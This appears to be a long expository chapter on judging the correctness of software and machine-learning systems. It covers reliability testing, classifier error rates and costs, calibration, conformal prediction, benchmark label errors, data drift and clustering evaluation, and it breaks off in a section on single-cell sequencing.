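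Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, ask what a tester with no prior opinion can conclude from a perfect record. After *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failure, the probability of a further *t* hours without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has only even odds of running another thousand without failure. To get even odds of a billion failure-free hours, a tester must first observe a billion of them.

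Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first and are left with the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a worse fault.

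Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that an input that is hard for one team is likely to be hard for another. Classifiers trained on the same past claims would presumably share even more of their mistakes.

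Aircraft software can enter service because regulators don't rely on testing alone. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that if a good understanding of the design gives engineers 95 per cent confidence that a system has no critical faults, *n* hours without failure support a forecast of about 10*n* more. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this applies to machine learning, where the behaviour comes from millions or billions of trained weights that nobody can explain in the same way.

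### Driverless cars

Driverless cars now provide a large real test of these limits. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. They calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher. Estimating the fleet's rate to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the rate matched the human one. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014, which would change the required death-free distance to between 214 and 272 million miles.

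Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to the RAND figure, which applies only if nobody dies. Waymo does not report deaths separately and considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. A fleet with the average death rate in the RAND report would have about three deaths over that distance, with roughly a 5 per cent chance of none.

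The evidence on more common harms is much stronger. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its human benchmark, or about 3 crashes instead of the 58 expected from the benchmark. It also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for the robotaxis against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

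These results apply only to particular operating conditions. Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways, the cities in the comparison get little or no snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The total also combines many software releases. Strictly speaking, each release is a new system with few miles of its own, so Waymo evaluates new releases separately before putting them on the road.

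At 25 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles is about 11 million hours, less than 4 per cent of the hours needed to demonstrate a failure rate of 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour. Matching human drivers may not satisfy the public. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it widely accepted that self-driving cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. By the RAND formula, demonstrating a hundredfold improvement on the human death rate would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

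### The benefits classifier on 10,000 claims

The office has an easier problem, because its classifier makes mistakes often enough to count. But a single accuracy figure can still mislead the office. Suppose an early version flags 95 per cent of misstated claims (its sensitivity) and clears 95 per cent of correct ones (its specificity). Suppose also that, of 10,000 claims, 1 per cent misstate income.

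| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstated | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Correct | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The classifier is right about 95 per cent of claims, but only 95 of its 590 flags, or about 16 per cent, are right. The other 495 are for people who reported their income correctly. Correct claims outnumber misstated ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than there are misstated claims. If 10 per cent of claims misstated income, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 68 per cent of flags right.

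This version gets 5 per cent of claims wrong, so it fails the office's 3 per cent limit, while the useless program that flags nobody gets only 1 per cent wrong and passes. The office would do better to set separate limits for missed claims and false flags.

Checking separate limits takes more test data. Only 100 of the 10,000 claims are misstated, so the Hoeffding margin for sensitivity is about 14 points, not 1.4. Reducing it to 1.4 would take 10,000 misstated claims, which requires either a random sample of about a million claims or a test set that deliberately includes more misstated ones. An average can also hide a high error rate in one group. If 500 of the claimants are self-employed and the classifier is wrong about 20 per cent of them, those errors add only one percentage point to the overall error rate.

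### What each error costs

Deciding how many false flags to accept for each claim caught requires judging how serious each kind of error is. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson distinguished two types of error in hypothesis testing, which correspond here to false flags and missed claims. Campolo traces the statistical use of "loss" to Abraham Wald, who wrote in 1939 that industrial statisticians could often express the importance of an error in money.

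Most classifiers produce a score before they give a yes or no, and someone chooses the threshold above which a claim gets a flag. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is misstated, *c*<sub>F</sub> the cost of a false flag and *c*<sub>M</sub> the cost of a missed claim, both compared with making the right decision. Flagging the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*<sub>F</sub>, and clearing it has an expected cost of *p* *c*<sub>M</sub>. Flagging is cheaper when

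$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}.$$

Suppose a needless inquiry costs 100, including some allowance for the claimant's distress, and a missed claim costs 1,900. The threshold is 100/(100 + 1,900), or 5 per cent. If a missed claim costs only 300, the threshold rises to 25 per cent.

The early version's flags are right 16 per cent of the time, so acting on them makes sense with the first set of costs but not with the second. With the first set, its errors cost 59,000 (495 false flags at 100 and 5 missed claims at 1,900), whereas clearing everyone would cost 190,000. With the second, its errors cost 51,000, whereas clearing everyone would cost 30,000. The classifier's error rates are the same in both cases, but the result changes with the costs the office assigns to missed claims and needless inquiries. Setting those costs is a policy decision that no test set can settle, and the office should record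 who made it.

### Calibration

The threshold rule works only if the classifier's scores really are probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if, among all claims with a score of *s*, a share *s* is in fact misstated:

$$P(\text{misstated} \mid \text{score} = s) = s.$$

To check this, the office can group claims with similar scores and compare each group's average score with what investigators find. Of 1,000 claims that score about 5 per cent, around 50 should turn out to be misstated. If only 20 do, the real probability is 2 per cent, and the office is opening inquiries that cost more than they save, even with the first set of costs. It can often correct such scores by using a separate set of claims to fit a conversion from scores to observed frequencies. But it also needs to investigate a random sample of low-scoring claims, or it will never learn how many of them are misstated.

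A perfectly calibrated classifier can still be useless. If 1 per cent of an office's claims are misstated, a classifier that gives every claim a score of 1 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help investigators choose which claims to examine. Scores can also be right on average but too high for one group and too low for another.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives a guarantee even if the model's scores are badly calibrated. Instead of a single answer, it produces a set of possible answers, which contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The common "split" version works like this:

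1. The office sets aside *n* claims with known answers that the classifier did not train on.
2. For each one, it calculates how poorly the right answer fits the classifier's output, for example 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to that answer.
3. It sorts these misfit values and takes the one at position 0.95(*n* + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff. With 999 claims, that is the 950th smallest.
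4. For a new claim, it keeps every answer whose misfit is no greater than the cutoff.

The result may be "correct", "misstated", both or neither. If it is both, the classifier can't rule out either answer, and the office might send the claim to a caseworker.

The guarantee assumes that the new claim comes from the same population as the 999. Its misfit value for the right answer is then equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 positions in the combined order, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being among the 950 smallest. Whenever it is, the set contains the right answer. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the classifier, but a poor classifier tends to produce larger, less informative sets.

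The 95 per cent is an average over new claims and over the choice of the 999, so the rate for a particular choice may be slightly lower. A more serious problem for the office is that it is also an average over all kinds of claim. A procedure that labelled every claim "correct" would be right for 99 per cent of them and exceed the target, but it would miss every misstated claim.

The office can fix this by calculating separate cutoffs for misstated and correct claims, which gives 95 per cent coverage within each group. Even then, a set that contains only "misstated" can be right much less than 95 per cent of the time. Suppose coverage is exactly 95 per cent in each group and every set contains one answer. Then 95 of the 100 misstated claims and 495 of the 9,900 correct ones get the answer "misstated", so that answer is again right only 16 per cent of the time.

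A claimant would want a guarantee that holds for people exactly like her. Statisticians have proved that when inputs can vary continuously, as incomes nearly do, no method can give this guarantee from a finite sample and keep its prediction sets small enough to be useful unless it makes assumptions about the population. The office could assume, for instance, that the chance of misstatement changes only gradually with income, but it would then need evidence for that assumption.

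## Wrong labels, disputed labels and changing data

The error rates in the previous section are reliable only if the reference labels are right and the test cases resemble those the system will handle in use. Confidence bounds account for chance in drawing the test cases, but not for a failure of either assumption. If the labels are bad, a larger test set only narrows the bounds around an incorrect error rate.

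### What wrong labels do to a score

Take a task with two possible answers. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy and *τ* the share of labels that are wrong, and suppose that label errors occur independently of the model's errors. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-\tau) + (1-a)\tau = (1-2\tau)a + \tau.$$

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives the same expression for a related quantity, the probability that an item has a positive label after random errors.

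If a model is right 98 per cent of the time and 5 per cent of the test labels are wrong, it scores 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.932, or 93.2 per cent. A perfect model would score 95 per cent. The invented benefits office would reject the 98 per cent model because its measured error of 6.8 per cent exceeds the 3 per cent limit, even though its true error is 2 per cent.

Anyone who knows *τ* can solve the formula for *a*, but a small error in *τ* noticeably changes the result. If the measured accuracy is 93.2 per cent, the calculated true accuracy is 97.0 per cent when 4 per cent of labels are assumed wrong and 99.1 per cent when 6 per cent are.

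Random label errors do less harm to comparisons between models. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains that they preserve the expected order. The formula multiplies the true gap between two models by 1 − 2*τ*, which is positive as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, so the more accurate model still has the higher expected score. With 5 per cent wrong labels, a true gap of one point shrinks to 0.9.

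Wrong labels do much more harm when one class is rare. Of the office's 10,000 test claims, 100 misstate income, and its early classifier flags 95 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. Suppose 1 per cent of the labels in each class are wrong. Then 99 misstated claims have the label "misstated", and so do 99 correct ones. The classifier flags about 94 of the misstated claims and 5 of the correct ones, so its measured sensitivity is 99 out of 198, or 50 per cent, when its true sensitivity is 95 per cent.

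All of this assumes that the model's errors are independent of the errors in the labels, which is often untrue. If the office's investigators habitually record gifts from relatives as income, a classifier trained on their files learns to do the same, and test labels from the same investigators count the mistake as correct. A classifier that reproduces every label, including the 5 per cent that are wrong, scores 100 per cent on the test with a true accuracy of 95 per cent. Its score would be almost seven points higher than that of the model with a true accuracy of 98 per cent.

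### Audits of answer keys

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3 per cent of labels are wrong in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged items for which a trained model favoured a different label. Five online workers then judged each flagged item, or a sample of them in the largest sets, and the researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five supported it. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the estimate was 2,916 wrong labels out of 50,000, or about 6 per cent. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the items the algorithm did not flag.

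Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on the two image sets that the researchers studied more closely. But on the mislabelled images, larger models tended to do better than smaller ones by the original labels and worse by the corrected ones. The larger models had learned systematic labelling mistakes, like the classifier that learns to treat gifts as income. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that one reward model, a model that scores the outputs of other models, agreed with 78 per cent of the labels that the audit had identified as wrong, compared with 38 per cent for its peers. It may have been trained on the benchmark or tuned too closely to it. The paper also warns that developers copy labels, including wrong ones, from old benchmarks into new ones.

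Recent audits of harder benchmarks have found far more faults. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. In June, after a human review, it released *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), which addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

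*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many subjects. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted it eight times, and a second group of experts made the decision. Where a question seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections. The audit left 668 items unchanged, found that 1,143 needed repair and classed 689 as uncertain. Some repairs affected only the worked solution, which doesn't count towards a model's score, so fewer than 1,143 answer keys were wrong. Models gained 7 to 10 points on average, but the seven in the main results kept their order, except that two were no longer tied.

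The order did change in an audit of two benchmarks for turning questions into database queries. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports faults in 52.8 per cent of 498 items in one and 62.8 per cent of 121 items in the other. One reference query swapped latitude and longitude. Another answered a question about grades 1 to 12 with figures that included kindergarten. When the researchers corrected a random sample of 100 items and retested 16 systems, some moved by as many as nine places. One system, CHESS, rose from seventh to first as its score went from 62 to 81 per cent. With 100 items, a few corrections can reorder systems with close scores, but they can't explain a rise of 19 points.

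MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. To produce its labels, GPT-4 extracted the facts from each note and scripts computed the score. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues had a newer model recompute the answers five times without seeing the originals, and kept an answer if at least four runs agreed. They concluded that at least 27 per cent of the test labels were probably wrong or impossible to compute from the note. Physicians then worked out 50 of the cases where the old and new labels differed most, and agreed with the new label in 74 per cent and the original in 20 per cent. Neither figure applies to the whole benchmark, because the researchers deliberately picked contentious cases. Testing leading models against the original labels understated their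 accuracy by 16 to 23 points. Wrong labels can also harm training. A model trained on the new labels scored 13.5 points higher on the physicians' cases than one trained on the old labels.

In the broadest audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent found major faults in 25.7 per cent of the tasks, ranging from 13.2 per cent in mathematics to 41.5 in medicine and 42.2 in safety. The faults include unclear instructions and broken test environments as well as wrong answers. People reviewed 56 of the major faults and fully confirmed 73 per cent of them, or 91 per cent counting partial matches. The true rate may therefore be nearer a fifth than a quarter, though the 56 came from only 12 benchmarks.

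Wrong labels matter most when models are nearly perfect. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, report that two models answered 94.7 per cent of a set of US medical licensing questions correctly. If 5 per cent of that answer key were wrong, a doctor who answered every question correctly could expect about the same score. To find questions where the key might be wrong, they looked for ones that all twelve of their main models missed and on which at least eight chose the same "wrong" answer. This is an easy way to decide what to recheck, but the models may instead share a misconception.

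### When competent people disagree

Some labels are careless mistakes that the person who made them would correct on a second look, but others remain in dispute no matter how carefully people check them.

The film reviews that Northcutt and colleagues checked include both wrong and disputed labels. The task was to say whether a review is positive or negative, and the algorithm flagged 1,310 labels as doubtful. For 725 of these, fewer than three of five workers supported the label. A majority chose the opposite label for 173 reviews, which suggests an ordinary error, and no answer had a majority for the other 552. The reference labels come from the reviewers' own star ratings, so a label may correctly record what the reviewer thought even when readers can't tell from the text.

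Medical specialists can be just as divided. The eight who judged MYCIN split evenly over its penicillin prescription. Their average agreement was 59 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent that two people would reach by tossing coins.

The audit of Humanity's Last Exam separated wrong answers from undecidable ones. Among the items that did not pass unchanged, 36.8 per cent of the answers were wrong in mathematics and 38.2 per cent in biology and medicine. In physics, engineering and the humanities, reviewers could not decide whether two thirds to three quarters of the answers were correct. Calling all of these "label errors" would hide the difference, and more careful annotators would help much more in mathematics than in those three fields.

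Suppose five investigators at the invented office examine a claimant who receives money from her mother every month. Three call it undeclared income and two call it a gift. A senior lawyer then reads the statute and decides that it is a gift. The office could record the label in three ways:

| Method | Label for this claim | What "accurate" means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | Misstated | The model gives the answer that most investigators gave |
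| Expert adjudication | Correct | The model gives the answer that the lawyer settled on |
| Whole distribution | 60% misstated, 40% correct | The model predicts how investigators divide |

A classifier that flags this claim is right by majority vote and wrong by adjudication.

Majority vote works well against careless errors. If five people are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time. But it doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share, and it gives a 3–2 split the same weight as a unanimous vote.

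Adjudication suits questions with an answer that some people are better placed to find. Jin and Zhu had two people assess each suspect database query independently, and all four authors discussed the cases on which the two disagreed. Whether a school's enrolment figure includes kindergarten is a matter of fact, so discussion should help. But the verdict can depend on who adjudicates. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's audit of the 731 programming tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, reports that researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the tasks broken, whereas a review with five software engineers per task identified 249. Ye and colleagues assigned one physician to each medical case, so their results don't show whether another physician would have answered differently.

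Keeping the whole distribution preserves the disagreement, which limits how well any single answer can do. In the penicillin case, neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable" can match more than half the specialists. A model can do better by predicting the split, and the office could grade it by the squared difference between the predicted and observed shares. This grading is unreliable with small panels, though. If competent people in general divide evenly on a question, a panel of five will still be unanimous about 6 per cent of the time.

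Adjudication seems right for the office, because the claimant's entitlement depends on what the law counts as income, not on a vote among investigators. The distribution is still worth keeping, because a 3–2 split shows where the guidance to investigators is unclear. Film reviews have no equivalent of the lawyer, and forcing a verdict would discard information for little gain.

### When cases in use differ from the test

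Even perfect labels describe only the cases that somebody collected. If *x* stands for the inputs and *y* for the right answer, three things can change after the test:

| What changes | What stays the same | Example at the invented office | Detectable without new labels? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The inputs, *P*(*x*) | The chance of each answer for a given input, *P*(*y* given *x*) | More claimants are self-employed | Yes |
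| The frequency of each class, *P*(*y*) | What each class looks like, *P*(*x* given *y*) | Misstatement becomes more common | Often, if that assumption holds |
| The relation between input and label, *P*(*y* given *x*) | Possibly everything visible | A new law exempts some earnings | Not in general |

A change in the mix of inputs can raise the overall error rate even if the model's accuracy on each kind of case stays the same. Suppose the classifier misclassifies 20 per cent of self-employed claimants and 2 per cent of everyone else. If 5 per cent of claimants are self-employed, its overall error is 2.9 per cent, just within the office's limit. If their share rises to 20 per cent, the error becomes 5.6 per cent. The office can detect the change by counting self-employed claimants, but it needs error rates for each group to calculate the effect on overall error.

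The office can estimate a change in class frequency from the share of claims that the classifier flags. With sensitivity *s*, a false-flag rate *r* among correct claims and a true share *π* of misstated claims, the share flagged is

$$q = s\pi + r(1-\pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{q-r}{s-r}.$$

For the early classifier, *s* is 0.95 and *r* is 0.05. If it used to flag 5.9 per cent of claims and now flags 14 per cent, the estimated share of misstated claims has risen from 1 to 10 per cent. This estimate is valid only if misstated and correct claims each look the same as before. A payroll provider that starts leaving a field blank could raise the share of flagged claims just as much.

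A change in the relation between inputs and correct labels is the hardest to notice. If a new law lets claimants keep small casual earnings without reporting them, the claims can stay the same and the classifier will flag the same ones. Some of those flags are now wrong, but no statistic computed from the inputs or the flags will change. To detect the error, someone has to read the law, or investigate a sample of new claims and compare the findings with the flags.

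Teams in industry mostly monitor what they can measure without labels. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, e-commerce and other technology businesses. Teams in six of the groups tracked statistics about their models' predictions, but teams in only three also tracked accuracy when feedback arrived. One team expected about 5 per cent of its predictions to be positive. It would treat a jump to 20 per cent as a sign of a problem with either the population or the model, but couldn't tell which from the jump alone.

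An e-commerce team discovered after a few months that one of its own filters had been excluding a quarter of its data. At a financial technology company, a changed setting in the intake of source data increased false positives, and tracing the cause took about two weeks. In both cases a fault inside the system changed the data, though the world outside may have stayed the same. Retraining on the latest data isn't a safe remedy. A participant described models that adapted to a temporary event and then performed worse once it was over.

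Acting on a prediction can also remove the label needed to check it. If a hospital treats a patient because a model predicts that she will be readmitted, and she stays well, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the treatment worked. One team in the study handled this by making predictions for a small share of its traffic without acting on them. Other teams could not, because of regulation or the risk of losses. The office has an easier option, which is to investigate a random sample of claims regardless of their scores and repeat this often enough to notice when the answers change.

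### Equal accuracy, opposite answers

Two models can have the same error rate and still give opposite answers about the same person, even if the labels are right and nothing has changed since the test. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) connects it to the "Rashomon effect", the fact that many different models can fit the same data equally well.

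Suppose the office trains two classifiers, and each gets 300 of the 10,000 test claims wrong. With only two possible answers, they disagree wherever exactly one of them is wrong. The number of disagreements can therefore range from zero, if they make the same 300 mistakes, to 600, or 6 per cent of the claims, if their mistakes don't overlap. Which classifier the office ends up with might depend on something as arbitrary as the order of the training examples.

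When one classifier flags a claimant and the other clears them, the claimant can't tell from the error rates which is right, because both rates are 3 per cent. The office could send such claims to a caseworker, which seems better than relying on one classifier. Even when the two agree, they may both be making the same mistake, or be right for a bad reason.

People who work on the same system may mean different things by a correct prediction. Leest and colleagues heard of this conflict in two of their seven sessions, though their study can't show how common it is. Data scientists tended to call predictions correct if they matched the probabilities in the population, for example a base rate of 10 per cent, whereas business stakeholders judged them by what the organisation needed, such as a steady rate of actions.

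At the invented office, a data scientist might be satisfied with the classifier because its scores average 1 per cent, the true share of misstated claims. A manager with enough staff for 600 inquiries a year would consider the same classifier faulty if it flagged 2,360 of the 40,000 claims. Raising the threshold would satisfy the manager without changing any scores, but some claimants would go from flagged to cleared even though neither their income nor the evidence for it had changed.

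## Unsupervised models: correctness as structure in the data

The clustering program at the invented benefits office has no reference labels, not even wrong ones, because nobody recorded beforehand which enquiries belong together.

Suppose the program places six enquiries on a line according to their wording, at positions 1, 2, 5, 6, 20 and 21. The enquiries at 1 and 2 are about reporting a new job, those at 5 and 6 are about reporting the loss of one, and those at 20 and 21 are about trouble logging in. The office could make two groups, changes in income and trouble with the website. It could also make three, because separate teams deal with people who start work and people who lose it. In both groupings, each enquiry is closer to the others in its group than to any outside it. If managers wanted to group enquiries by urgency, they would need a different measure of distance and would probably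 get different groups.

Other unsupervised methods have the same difficulty. Anomaly detection looks for items unlike the rest. The enquiry at 21 is the most unusual by distance from the average position, about 9, but no enquiry stands out by distance to its nearest neighbour, because that distance is one step for all of them. Dimension reduction compresses each item's many measurements into a few, often two so that people can view the items on a map. What it should preserve depends on what they want to see. Feature discovery looks for recurring patterns from which a program can rebuild each item, and different sets of patterns may do this about equally well.

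### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Perhaps one could still say in general how a good clustering method behaves. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered functions that take the distances between items and return one division into groups. He set three conditions:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the groups unchanged.
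- Richness: for every possible division into groups, some set of distances makes the function return it.
- Consistency: if no distance within a group grows and no distance between groups shrinks, the groups stay the same.

No function meets all three. Suppose one did, and take the two groupings of the six enquiries. By richness, the function returns the two groups for some table of distances and the three groups for another. Say that the shortest distance within a group is 3 and the longest between groups is 20 in the first table, and that these distances are 1 and 12 in the second. Dividing every distance in the second table by 4 turns them into 0.25 and 3, and by scale invariance the function still returns the three groups.

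A third table has distances of 0.25 within each pair, 3 between the two pairs about jobs, and 20 between those four enquiries and the remaining two. No distance within the two groups is larger than in the first table, and none between them is smaller, so by consistency the function must return two groups. The same is true of the three groups when compared with the rescaled second table, so the function must also return three groups, which is a contradiction. The argument works for any starting numbers, because one can always shrink the second table far enough.

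The theorem rules out a universal method that meets all three conditions for any set of distances, but it doesn't show that any particular clustering is bad. Natural methods can meet any two of the conditions. For example, a program that joins all items less than a fixed distance apart, directly or through a chain of others, meets every condition except scale invariance. A program that always makes exactly three groups lacks richness, but an office with three teams has little need for it.

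*Measures of Clustering Quality* (Ackerman and Ben-David, 2008) argues that the contradiction comes largely from Kleinberg's formalism. Consistency requires that stronger evidence for a grouping not count against it, which seems reasonable, but it also requires that no other grouping overtake it. In the paper's example, six clusters move until they form three tight bunches. The six-cluster grouping is as good as before, but a three-cluster grouping now looks better.

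They therefore set conditions for quality measures, which score a grouping of some data. Their version of consistency requires that the same movements not worsen a grouping's score, but it allows another grouping's score to improve more. Scale invariance and richness carry over easily, and several measures meet all the conditions.

This shows that one can score clusterings without contradiction, but more than one measure meets the conditions. For the six enquiries, two of Ackerman and Ben-David's measures favour different numbers of groups. Both use one enquiry to represent each group. "Relative margin" divides each enquiry's distance to its own representative by its distance to the next nearest representative, then takes the average. Lower is better, so it favours two groups, which score 0.12, over three, which score 0.19. "Additive margin" uses the difference between those distances, divided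 by the average distance within groups. Higher is better, so it favours three groups, which score 7.0, over two, which score 5.2.

The quantity that a clustering algorithm minimises can't show whether its grouping is correct. K-means, a common example, minimises the sum of squared distances between each point and its group's average. For the six enquiries, that sum is 17.5 with two groups, 1.5 with three and 0 with six groups of one, so splitting groups always appears to improve the result.

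A program can also return nested groups, with the four job enquiries in one group and the two pairs inside it. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* that such methods can meet close analogues of all three conditions, and that infinitely many do. These methods can differ a great deal, but any finite number of them will all return the clusters that are sufficiently well separated. The office would still have to decide which level of grouping to use when assigning its staff.

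### Testing a clustering

Internal measures use only the data and the grouping. The best known is the silhouette. For each item, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its group, and *b* its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

which is near 1 if the item sits comfortably in its group and negative if it is closer to another. The score of a grouping is the average over all items.

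| Position | *a*, two groups | *b*, two groups | *s*, two groups | *a*, three groups | *b*, three groups | *s*, three groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.33 | 19.5 | 0.83 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 18.5 | 0.86 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 2.67 | 15.5 | 0.83 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 3.33 | 14.5 | 0.77 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 1 | 16.5 | 0.94 | 1 | 14.5 | 0.93 |
| 21 | 1 | 17.5 | 0.94 | 1 | 15.5 | 0.94 |
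| Average | | | 0.86 | | | 0.81 |

Splitting the job enquiries into two pairs makes their groups tighter, but it also leaves each pair close to the other, which lowers the silhouette score more than the tightness raises it. The score is therefore higher for two groups than for three, although the office has good reason to want three.

The silhouette score is highest for compact groups that lie far apart. A ring of points around a central blob can score poorly because points on opposite sides of the ring are far from each other, even though most people would see two clusters. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021) notes that large distances inside a well-separated cluster are tolerable in some applications and unacceptable in others, so it reports several aspects of quality separately. The silhouette also can't be computed for a single group,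 so it can't show that the data would be better left undivided.

External measures compare the grouping with labels from somewhere else. The Rand index is the share of pairs of items on which the two agree, meaning that both put the pair together or both keep it apart. Unrelated groupings also agree on many pairs by chance, and the adjusted Rand index corrects for this. If *A* is the number of pairs together in both groupings, *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub> the numbers together in each, and *N* the number of all pairs, then

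$$\text{ARI} = \frac{A - S_1S_2/N}{(S_1+S_2)/2 - S_1S_2/N}.$$

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 on average for random ones. Suppose a caseworker sorted the six enquiries into the three groups by hand. The two-group solution then has *A* = 3, *S*<sub>1</sub> = 7, *S*<sub>2</sub> = 3 and *N* = 15, so it scores 0.44, and the three-group solution scores 1.

The adjusted Rand index measures agreement with whichever labels somebody chose. If the labels recorded the language of each enquiry, and each pair contained one in English and one in Spanish, the three groups would score −0.36, even though they would still group the enquiries by topic just as well.

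The office could also test stability by drawing two random subsets of its enquiries, clustering each one, and computing the adjusted Rand index for the enquiries in both. If the average over many repetitions is low, the groups depend on which enquiries happened to arrive. In *Towards a Statistical Theory of Clustering*, von Luxburg and Ben-David (2005) argue that the error bounds used for classifiers don't suit clustering in general, and suggest stability and proofs of convergence as the main replacements. They want a clustering to reveal structure in the source of the data and to become more reliable as the sample grows.

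A stable result can be meaningless. If thousands of enquiries are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 100, k-means with two groups will split them close to 50 almost every time, even though there is no gap there. A program that puts everything in one group is also perfectly stable. Stability tests are therefore more useful for finding bad clusterings than for confirming good ones. The same is true of checks on the program itself, such as reordering the enquiries to see whether the groups change.

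The office could also test whether the groups are useful for a later task, for example by trying each grouping for a month and comparing how long people wait for an answer. This comes closest to what managers want to know, but the result applies only to that task, and a shorter wait doesn't show that the groups mean anything. Sending enquiries to three teams at random might also shorten the wait by spreading the work, so a fair trial would include a random grouping.

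### Do true clusters exist?

Many researchers test clustering methods on data with known classes and count a method as better if it recovers them. This makes sense if every item has a true class that isn't given to the method, as an animal belongs to a species whether or not anybody has identified it. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) calls the search for such classes a "realist" aim and contrasts it with "constructive" aims, where people divide data for practical reasons, whether or not an essential difference separates the groups.

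Even for realists, the known classes may not be the only real ones. Animals also differ by sex and age, so a program that sorts a mixed collection by age has found a real grouping, even though it scores badly against species labels. The 2021 comparison of nine methods, which used 30 data sets with a "true" classification, suggests that a clustering that differs from the known classes might be more interesting scientifically than one that reproduces them.

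von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, argue that nobody can evaluate a clustering without knowing why the user wants it and what happens to it afterwards. They would rather have a taxonomy of clustering problems than keep looking for an algorithm that is best in every field. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, also ties truth in clustering to context and aims, and asks researchers to state which idea of a true cluster they are using. He doesn't think that anything goes, however. People keep running into distinctions that reality seems to force on them, whatever they would prefer.

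The purpose-based view seems right for the benefits office. Its managers can justify three groups by pointing to three teams, and someone there is accountable for that choice. The view is less satisfying in biology, where a group of cells can be useful for organising data and still be a mistake. A realist who wants to show that a cluster is a cell type needs evidence from outside the clustering.

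### Cell types that turned out to be artefacts

Single-cell sequencing uses RNA to measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells or nuclei. Biologists cluster the results and treat each cluster as a possible cell type. But preparing the tissue breaks some cells open, and their RNA can end up in the measurements of other cells.

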